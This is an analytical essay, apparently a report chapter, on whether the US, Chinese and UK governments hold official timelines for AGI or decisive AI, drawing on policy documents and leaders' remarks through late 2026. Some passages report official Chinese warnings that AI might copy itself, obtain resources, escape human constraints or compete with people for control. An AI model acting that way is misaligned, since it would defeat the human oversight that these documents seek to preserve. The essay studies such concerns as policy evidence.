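The Soviet government kept its first nuclear test secret, but the US Air Force and government scientists detected it, and Truman announced it on September 23, 1949. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* documents the episode. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs. A government might develop decisive AI inside an ordinary-looking data centre, with no explosion to detect. Inspectors could count the chips there, but nobody knows how many chips decisive AI would require.

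The forecasters of the 1940s also had an easier task than forecasters of decisive AI. As Gordin points out, they were watching one rival develop one technology that the United States had already built and understood in detail. They still missed the date by years. Forecasters of decisive AI have no finished example to study. Companies also hold much of the relevant secret information, so a government may not know how far its own country has progressed.

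Of the three cases, Reykjavik is the closest to AI in this respect. Satellites and radar could have observed a test in space, but a successful test against one missile would not have shown that SDI could stop a thousand missiles fitted with countermeasures. Similarly, tests of a new AI system might convince both governments that it could break into military networks without showing whether the victim could repair its defences in time.

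Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but the two see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having. A state that was late to the atomic bomb could eventually reach a stable balance with a rival that had more of them. If there is no such point for AI, a government that underestimates how soon AI will matter may not get the same chance to catch up.

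## What the United States government expects

The US government appears to have published no official estimate of when AGI or decisive AI will arrive. Outsiders have to infer what it expects from policy documents, programmes and remarks, most of which mention timing only loosely. In 1948, by contrast, the CIA made an official forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb, which was wrong but which the rest of the government could plan around or dispute.

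### The last months of the Biden administration

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI. According to the White House's summary, its premise was that advances in the most capable AI would have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near future". *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024) called leadership in the most advanced models vital for national security "in coming years". Either phrase could mean two years or ten.

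Biden explained this vagueness in the memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote that predicting technological change with certainty was impossible, but that the forces behind recent progress showed "little sign of abating". He listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. AI might therefore continue to become more powerful and general.

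This is a planning assumption under which agencies were to prepare for continued progress without committing to a view on AGI. An official who expected AGI in 2027 and one who expected it in 2045 could both have accepted it.

The studies Biden ordered were mostly about who was ahead. He gave his chief economic adviser 180 days to assess the competitive advantages of the American AI industry and the risks to them, and gave the intelligence agencies the same time to work out how foreign actors might disrupt the supply chain. Neither task required a forecast of when AI would reach any particular level.

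The memorandum also has a classified annex. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes Maher Bitar, a National Security Council official, who said in advance that a portion would remain secret. The annex could contain a forecast, although the public text describes it as covering sensitive security issues such as how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

Four weeks later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body Congress created in 2000, went much further. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the commission as well respected in Washington. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission set a high bar for AGI, defining it as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive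 domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

The recommendation makes sense only if AGI is close enough to race for, but the commission did not say how close. The original Manhattan Project took about three years and the Apollo programme took eight, and the commission's advice would fit either timeline. It also gave no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. The commission can only advise, so its view is evidence of what some well-placed people in Washington believed, and Beijing would be wrong to read it as the government's forecast.

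Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, was more specific after leaving office. He told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within the next couple of years, quite likely while Donald Trump was president. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Biden's other advisers shared Buchanan's expectation, "the near future" in October 2024 meant a little over four years at most.

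That condition is very uncertain. The interview was headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", but it gave one former official's forecast, made when he no longer had to defend a policy based on it.

### Doubts and plans in Trump's first year

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race for global dominance but gives no date for AGI. The White House later described it as a call to remove regulations that hinder American leadership in AI. The plan also warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks in the near future, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The two administrations used almost the same words about timing, although they disagreed sharply about regulation.

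The following month David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the idea of a rapid take-off to AGI in a post on X. He argued that the pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models were instead clustering around similar levels of performance. Sacks was mainly disputing how fast AI would improve and whether one developer would pull ahead. Someone could agree with him on both points and still expect AGI by 2030, though people often cite the post as an official statement that AGI is far away. The post also dates from the summer of 2025, and the models he was describing are now several generations old.

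The administration's largest scientific programme does not show when the government expects AGI either. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform for research. Its stated purpose in the executive order (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*) is to speed up scientific discovery. That would be worth doing whether AGI was three years away or thirty, even though the order might look like the Manhattan Project that the commission had wanted.

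In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Former Biden officials were furious. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that their objections depended on superintelligence being imminent. It defended the sales by claiming that AI progress had plateaued, which later models have shown to be wrong. But the link it drew between chips and timelines still suggests a way to infer the government's expectations about AI from the chips it allowed to be sold.

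Suppose that selling a batch of chips brings the United States a benefit worth 1. If decisive AI arrives while the chips are in use, the help they gave China harms the United States by an amount L. A government that weighs only these two things will sell if it thinks the probability of decisive AI in that period is below 1/L.

| Cost to the United States if decisive AI arrives (L) | The sale implies a probability below |
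|---|---|
| 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |

Inferring the probability from the sale requires knowing L, and officials disagree about L. An official who believes that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology may think they do no harm, and would approve them even if decisive AI were certain to arrive next year. The policy was also unstable. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again just before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. The change might reflect a shorter timeline, but it might equally have been a way to gain leverage before the meeting.

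Congress has ordered a study that could produce something closer to an estimate of AI timelines. In December 2025 it passed a defence policy law requiring the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must examine AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and analyse how the technology could develop over several time horizons. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. For now, the law shows only that Congress considers AGI plausible enough for the Pentagon to plan for.

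### Acting on what models can already do

In June 2026 the administration turned to the dangers of particular models. Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with cyberattacks and does not mention AGI. Under the order, officials use classified benchmarks to test how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

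The order gave agencies 30 days to make cyber defence a priority and 60 days to design the testing process and the voluntary framework. These short deadlines imply that the government believed AI with dangerous hacking abilities already existed or would within months. The order provided no new money, but it called on the budget office to find existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect software flaws.

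Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on July 1. Lawfare described these events in October 2026 and concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, whatever the order said.

This was costly to a leading American company, which makes it stronger evidence of sincere concern than a speech would be. But the concern was about models that had already been built. A government could do this while believing that AGI was decades off, just as it could ban a dangerous pathogen without predicting when anyone would engineer a worse one. Because the testing threshold is classified, Beijing cannot tell how close American officials think the newest models are to it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release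 any information about the framework.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump himself spoke about AI more often in September 2026, as he prepared to host Xi in Washington. On September 21, responding to technology executives who had warned that AI could threaten humanity, he insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). This is probably the closest he came that month to giving a timeline, but it concerns a robot uprising, and AI could upset the military balance without causing one.

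The next day Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would rename AI "super intelligence". RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he thought the word "artificial" undersold the technology. He also called proposals for international supervision of AI a "globalist scheme". On the day of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

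After the summit, Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). These remarks suggest a high reservation value, since a leader that expects to win will ask for more. But a negotiator can't infer from them when he expects the race to end, or whether he thinks it will end at all. The timing matters because, in the earlier example of a leader and a follower, a large lead was worth much more when decisive AI was likely to arrive soon.

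The September 29 order that made the new name official is no more informative, and it changed no technical threshold. The White House said the order inaugurated "The Era of Super Intelligence", which a foreign reader could easily take to mean that machines had overtaken people. The name came from Trump's speech and a poll of his social media followers. Stanciuc reported that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

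It did give Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a proper definition of super intelligence for Congress. A definition that required abilities beyond those of people would let officials say whether any system had met it. One that kept the existing legal meaning of AI would leave official statements about super intelligence as ambiguous as before.

The administration has meanwhile been enforcing the use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On October 6 the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term in court filings "when appropriate", according to *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY". By late November he was saying that the new one would be mandatory in the United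 States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

His tone about the technology changed too. In mid-October he called for AI not to be allowed to become "too super", according to *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) from RT, another Russian state outlet. In November he said that it "may be too super". These remarks are hard to reconcile with his comparison with hoaxes a few weeks earlier. If he was serious, he had come to accept that AI could become too powerful, and perhaps that it was already close. He could also have been playing on the name.

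After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, it was still unclear what Trump meant by superintelligence. He said that he and Xi were both very interested in it but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance. If one leader is thinking of a chatbot and the other of a machine that outthinks every general, they can discuss superintelligence without finding out whether their timelines match.

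A president's remarks, like those of other officials, are weak evidence of what the government expects. But Trump can decide whether the United States signs an agreement, so a passing belief of his could matter more than a careful forecast by an agency he ignores.

### What company leaders tell officials

Many statements about what "Washington" expects come from companies. The 2024 memorandum acknowledged that most recent AI progress had occurred outside government and that much of the expertise was in the private sector. Officials therefore depend on forecasts from people with a financial interest in those forecasts.

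*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a private report, shows how these forecasts enter the policy debate. It opens by stating that private American laboratories believe they are about to develop superintelligence, and that they could be right. It then cites the commission's call for a Manhattan Project as evidence of growing demand for government involvement. The commission was itself exposed to the industry's views, so it and the laboratories may not have concluded separately that superintelligence was near. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the AGI recommendation, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the Pentagon.

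In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who writes for the Asia Society, describes American strategy as resting on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage. He says the loudest supporters of this belief are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. The hundreds of billions of dollars he cites as a result of the belief are largely private investment. They are evidence of what companies expect, but the government can let companies build data centres without sharing their forecast.

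By September 2026 the heads of some of the largest technology companies were calling for AI development to slow down, so a commercial motive could no longer explain everything that executives were telling the government. Some members of Congress agreed with them, but Trump refused. Three days later the leaders of several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a document alongside him to mark the new name. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government was thus cooperating closely with people whose warnings the president had just dismissed, and their signatures are no evidence that he had adopted their timelines.

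### Intelligence agencies and the new Congress

In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That date is an estimate of when China aims to lead, not of when AGI will arrive. China could reach its goal by selling ordinary AI to most of the world, or miss it even if AGI arrived in 2028.

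Congress may soon press officials to say more clearly what they expect. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But the candidates campaigned mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are problems with existing AI. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that Trump spent the days after the elections praising the "riches" that AI would bring. The two sides can argue about these issues without estimating when AGI will arrive.

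### Whether there is an official estimate

None of the main items since 2024 qualifies as an official stated date.

| Date | Item | Kind of evidence | What it implies about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Planning assumption | Significant effects "in the near future" |
| November 2024 | The commission's AGI proposal | Planning assumption of an advisory body | AGI is close enough to race for |
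| March 2025 | Buchanan's interview | Remark by a former official | Probably before January 2029 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Planning assumption | New security risks in the near future |
| August 2025 | Sacks's post | Remark | No rapid take-off |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Spending | Nothing specific |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips | Costly policy, comparable to spending | Depends on the assumed cost of helping China |
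| December 2025 | Pentagon study of advanced AI | Planning assumption | AGI is worth planning for |
| June 2026 | Order on access to models, and the forced withdrawal | Planning assumption and costly policy | Dangerous hacking ability now or within months |
| September to November 2026 | Trump's comments | Remarks | Nothing consistent |

American policy does imply some beliefs. Both administrations planned for AI to keep improving and treated a lead over China as valuable, and by mid-2026 officials were acting as though the best models were already dangerous in one field. These beliefs fit AGI arriving in 2028, but they also fit a long series of useful, sometimes hazardous products that never gives anyone lasting dominance. Graylin may be right that many people in Washington assume the race will be decisive, but the official documents do not commit the government to that view.

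A secret estimate may exist, but outside experts have still asked for better information. In August 2026 CNAS urged the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. It also recommended that officials rehearse a scenario in which Washington must decide whether to block a Chinese AGI project, which would be hard to decide without some view of how close China was.

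If Washington has no settled timeline, the bargaining problem differs from the one in Fearon's model, where each side knows its own strength and has a reason to misrepresent it. Washington would have no estimate to misrepresent, and Beijing could not learn the American view even from perfect intelligence. Officials with different expectations could also push for conflicting policies. Before the two governments could exchange forecasts, Washington would have to produce one, and the Pentagon committee's report is the first scheduled occasion for it to do so.

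## What the Chinese government expects

The Chinese government, like the US government, appears to have published no date for AGI or decisive AI. It does publish target dates for how widely China should use AI, and since 2024 Chinese official texts have discussed the danger of losing control of AI more and more openly. The table ranks six texts roughly by how far each commits the state.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Dates it contains |
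|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | China's top leader | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | The Party leadership and the national legislature | Runs to 2030, with no date for AGI |
| "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | The State Council, China's cabinet | 2027, 2030 and 2035, all for the use of AI |
| Plans for an AI law, November 2026 | The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | None |
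| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | The internet regulator, which oversaw the earlier versions | None |
| Essay in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The Communist Party's theory journal | None |

The essay comes last because it binds no agency to do anything, although the journal itself has high political standing.

### Dates for using AI

AI Plus is a policy for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be in use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati calls these targets aspirations in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. Some observers think they are meant to show officials and companies where to direct their efforts.

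The adoption dates are weak evidence about whether the Chinese government expects AGI. A government that expected only better chatbots and factory robots could have chosen them, and so could one that expected AGI by 2030 and wanted the economy to be ready. But a government that believed one breakthrough would soon settle the contest between states would have little reason to measure success by adoption in 2035.

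China's 15th Five-Year Plan guides policy until 2030. Economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Only one clause concerns AGI. It encourages China to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". One participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took the clause as a declaration that China would build AGI. Others replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might only mean AI that is useful for many tasks.

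The plan's next sentence helps settle the translation. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models", the technology behind chatbots. The drafters therefore seem to have meant something beyond these models, although they did not say how capable it would have to be.

Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, infers that Beijing regards AGI as a longer-term goal that will take a few years, because the clause is in the five-year plan but the government's work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She prefers the "general-purpose" translation, but her inference holds under either. It is about as close as anyone has come to finding an AI timeline in an official Chinese plan, and the evidence is thin. The omission suggests that the government did not expect to deliver AGI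 in 2026, but does not show how much later it expected to do so.

Chinese regulators may also have less need for a forecast than a government that tries to legislate in advance. The legal scholar Angela Zhang notes that the plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. A government that works this way can put off estimating when AGI will arrive. It could also be slow to see the point of a treaty against a danger that has not yet appeared.

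The planning agency's programme for international cooperation on AI follows the same priorities. Yicai's *NDRC Releases AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan* (2026) reproduces the text, which covers data, computing power, open-source software, industrial uses, training, standards, safety and ethics, but contains no goal or date for AGI.

### Growing concern about losing control

Official safety documents have changed much faster than the economic plans. China's internet regulator oversaw the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework's drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later they added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence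 might come first.

Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Version 3.0, released in September 2026, describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. In two years, the drafters had gone from a possibility they could not exclude to a trend they thought had begun. This change is consistent with their AI timelines getting shorter. But the framework does not say how long the trend will take to produce dangerous systems, and Thorbecke thinks its simultaneous release in English was clearly aimed at Western readers.

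Xi raised the subject himself between the second and third versions, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He described AI as "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for constantly improved measures to "forestall loss of control". The translation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations chosen because they show a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. It is therefore a poor guide to how common such statements are, but it does include an earlier statement on the same theme. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

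Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech that it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. In January he had warned the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, about future technologies in general. She cautions that Chinese officials use "control" in several senses, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, so Xi may have meant AI that resists its operators or AI that spreads forbidden opinions.

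Xiaomeng Lu, a consultant writing in the same collection, attributes the change to China's position in the race. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the most advanced models as distant and low-priority. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, official language has become more forward-looking. If she is right, Beijing's expectations depend partly on its own laboratories' progress, and the gap with Washington could narrow without diplomacy. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere, because a government that wants to lead on global AI rules also benefits from sharing other countries' concerns.

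Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI, which companies release for anyone to download and modify. This suggests that Beijing does not expect its next model to be decisive, though it could give away today's models and still plan to keep a decisive one. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor, argues that open models give China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, a motive unrelated to AGI. The policy may also be changing. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported ten days before the speech that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the regulators feared the models' behaviour or the loss of Chinese know-how.

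In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Like Washington's orders in June, his warning was a response to hacking abilities that already existed. The two governments could therefore agree about a present danger while holding very different AI timelines.

On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and write safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). China still had no national law devoted to AI. Wang also said that the year's safety incidents showed that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, according to Eastmoney's *AI Safety Challenges Require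 All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026).

This announcement is weaker evidence of urgency than it sounds. The justice minister had promised faster research on AI legislation in March. In July the agency's spokesman promised a faster law, but also called for more innovation and wider use so that AI would develop both quickly and steadily (TMTPost's *NDRC Will Speed Up the AI Law* (2026)). None of the three statements included a date for a bill.

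### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Communist Party's Central Committee explains its theory. Officials across China read it to learn how the leadership wants them to understand a subject. On November 16, 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, it published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

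An intelligence explosion usually means a process in which AI improves its own design, each improvement speeds up the next, and ability rises very quickly. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is less precise. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could describe any period of rapid progress. An author who used the term may have accepted the self-reinforcing mechanism behind many of the shortest American timelines, or may only have been describing the past two years.

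Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Chinese scientists have said more alarming things. Zeng Yi, for example, told an interviewer in 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published his views in January 2026 in *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, but as those of a named scientist talking with one of its commentators. An expert commentary on the regulator's website had also mentioned threats to human survival. The warning in *Qiushi* was part of the argument of an essay on how China should approach global governance.

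As jacquesthibs points out, others may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the text gives this reading some support. Qing Yuan's byline lists no office or affiliation. The essay quotes Xi twice, but neither quotation mentions an intelligence explosion or human survival. The warning takes up one sentence, and most of the essay is about the shortcomings of global AI governance, such as slow negotiations and weak enforcement, and how governments should address them.

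The essay's recommendations are also mild for a text that raises the possibility of extinction. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but proposes neither a slowdown nor a limit on training. Governments would build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay describes global AI governance as a long-term project and AI's prospects as highly uncertain. An author who expected an intelligence explosion within two or three years would presumably have proposed more urgent measures.

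Even so, the sentence was probably deliberate. On November 27 the journal's website republished the first part of the essay as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, with the warning unchanged. Arcesati had noted that a July essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, was more concerned with preserving human judgement and power than with superintelligence. The November essay therefore broadened what an author could say there about AI. The leadership now seems to permit this belief in authoritative discussion, which is well short of adopting it.

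### Two readings of the same policies

Analysts disagree about whether these documents show that China is preparing for AGI. One camp holds that Beijing puts the use of AI in industry first and does not plan around an early AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of an escalating race misleading because Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development. The evidence for this view includes the AI Plus targets, the single clause on AGI in the five-year plan and the absence of AGI from the annual work report. Prominent figures in Chinese technology have also publicly defended this priority. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, has said that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI.

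Others believe AGI is already central to the strategy. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that widespread use of AI and progress at the frontier support each other. Widespread use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs make China independent of foreign technology. On this view, AI Plus is not evidence that the government is indifferent to AGI.

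Johnson traces the goal back to the 2017 national AI plan, whose research aims included theory for "general" AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city published measures in 2023 for exploring new paths to AGI, Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai set out its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and gain an advantage.

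The institutes and local programmes are Johnson's best evidence, because they involve money and staff. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) likewise finds that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring approaches to AGI other than large models. Some of Johnson's other evidence depends on a generous reading. He concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. He also treats a 2025 industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but Qian finds that the five-year plan distinguishes that phrase from AGI. He describes the dates in AI Plus as milestones for AGI-related goals, but those milestones measure how many people and businesses use AI.

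Chinese progress has also changed the debate. Two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, came as a surprise. A 2026 article in The Wire China blamed this on analysts who had taken China's focus on industrial uses of AI as proof that it was not "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). The models show that Chinese companies were working at the frontier, but not that the government had expected AGI, since a company can build an excellent model just to sell it.

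Johnson and the sceptics are partly answering different questions. Johnson addresses how important AGI is to Beijing, while the sceptics mostly address what officials do first. A government could regard AGI as vital, expect it around 2040 and spend the years until then putting AI into factories. So even if Johnson is entirely right, that doesn't show when Beijing expects AGI.

Qian places Beijing between the camps, calling it "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She also explains why the two countries may expect AGI at different dates while watching similar developments. Many American developers expect AI to automate programming and then AI research, which would produce AGI quickly. Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires a body. In their account, a robot improves its own model by acting in the physical world and learning from the results, a slower cycle that depends on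 factories and sensors as well as chips. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi.

China's shortage of advanced chips may encourage this view. The shortage puts China at a disadvantage if AGI depends mainly on computing power, but its manufacturing becomes an advantage if AGI depends on robots and data from the physical world. A longer timeline also gives its chip industry time to catch up. Qian suspects that these incentives and sincere belief have developed together, and she thinks American ideas about AGI reflect American advantages in the same way. This resembles the self-serving bias in the lawsuit experiments, where each side read the same case file in its own favour.

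Qian also warns against searching Chinese texts for American vocabulary. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that fed its own experience back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, but many Americans would have described both that way. A Chinese official could honestly tell an American that AGI was far off while funding work the American considered the last step before it.

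### Company leaders

Chinese company leaders have been more willing than officials to discuss AGI, but they disagree about it. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Tencent has invested heavily in world models, which predict how surroundings will change and which some Chinese researchers consider a path to AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The same writer has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's statement is an obvious exception.

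Thorbecke reports that after American warnings in 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". His remarks suggest how a country that is behind in AI can regard a danger as real elsewhere but not yet urgent at home, though they give no date for AGI. In negotiations, such a country's government might see a cap on training as a demand to stop before its own AI was advanced enough to pose the risk.

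These remarks are weak evidence of what the state expects. Executives have shares to sell and researchers to recruit, and the head of the AI company Z.ai described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before its stock market listing. Li's estimate also predates the models that changed many people's minds. According to Costigan, Chinese officials give companies cues about what to emphasise, whereas the AGI debate in the United States mostly follows statements from laboratories. Chinese executives who talk about factories and hospitals may therefore be repeating official priorities, and citing them to confirm those priorities could count the same evidence twice.

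Scientists also influence the government. Qian finds that those who want to build AGI present their research as a contribution to AI Plus, and that some of their ideas later appeared in the five-year plan. An executive's forecast might therefore be an early sign of future policy, but nobody outside the government can tell which forecasts its leaders have accepted.

### Reasons to say little

China is behind the United States in the most advanced models, which may give it reason to play down its expectations. If Beijing said it expected decisive AI soon, Washington might tighten chip controls or speed up its own projects. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, the follower also got better terms when the leader thought decisive AI was distant.

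An example shows how much this weakens the evidence from silence. Suppose an American analyst starts with a 50 percent belief that Beijing privately expects decisive AI within ten years. The analyst also assumes that Beijing's plans would appear to forecast this 90 percent of the time if Beijing expected it, and 10 percent of the time if it did not. If the plans contain no such forecast, the analyst should lower the estimate to 10 percent. But if a government with that expectation would reveal it only 30 percent of the time, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 44 percent.

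Concealment does not explain why official texts have become more alarming since 2024. Beijing might have another motive, since a country that is behind in AI can gain if its warnings persuade the leader to slow down. But Chinese officials have also dismissed some American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering meant to hold China back. A simpler explanation is that different parts of the government worry about different things.

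Censorship makes public debate in China a poor substitute for official forecasts. In April 2025 two large Chinese news sites published an article about *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years amid a race with China. The article's timeline left out everything about China. The author may have been cautious, the editors may have cut the material, or officials may have ordered the omission. But the scenario's own website remained accessible in China, and users of a popular discussion forum argued about the race fairly freely. Outsiders who see a gap in Chinese coverage cannot tell whether the government considers the subject too important to discuss, too sensitive for other reasons, or too minor to censor.

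## What the United Kingdom government expects

The British government also appears to have published no date for AGI or decisive AI. But it has described possible futures in more detail than the US or Chinese governments have, and one of its agencies measures how quickly AI models are improving.

| Date | Item | What it implies about timing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Urgency, but no date |
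| 2023 to 2024 | Government Office for Science scenarios | Five versions of 2030, without probabilities |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | A conditional forecast for 2029 |
| December 2025 | AI Security Institute's trends report | Measured rates of progress, but no date for AGI |
| September 2026 | Parliamentary committee's call for an AI bill | Urgency about harms that already exist |
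| November 2026 | Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning | A tipping point is near, but no date |

### Bletchley and the scenarios for 2030

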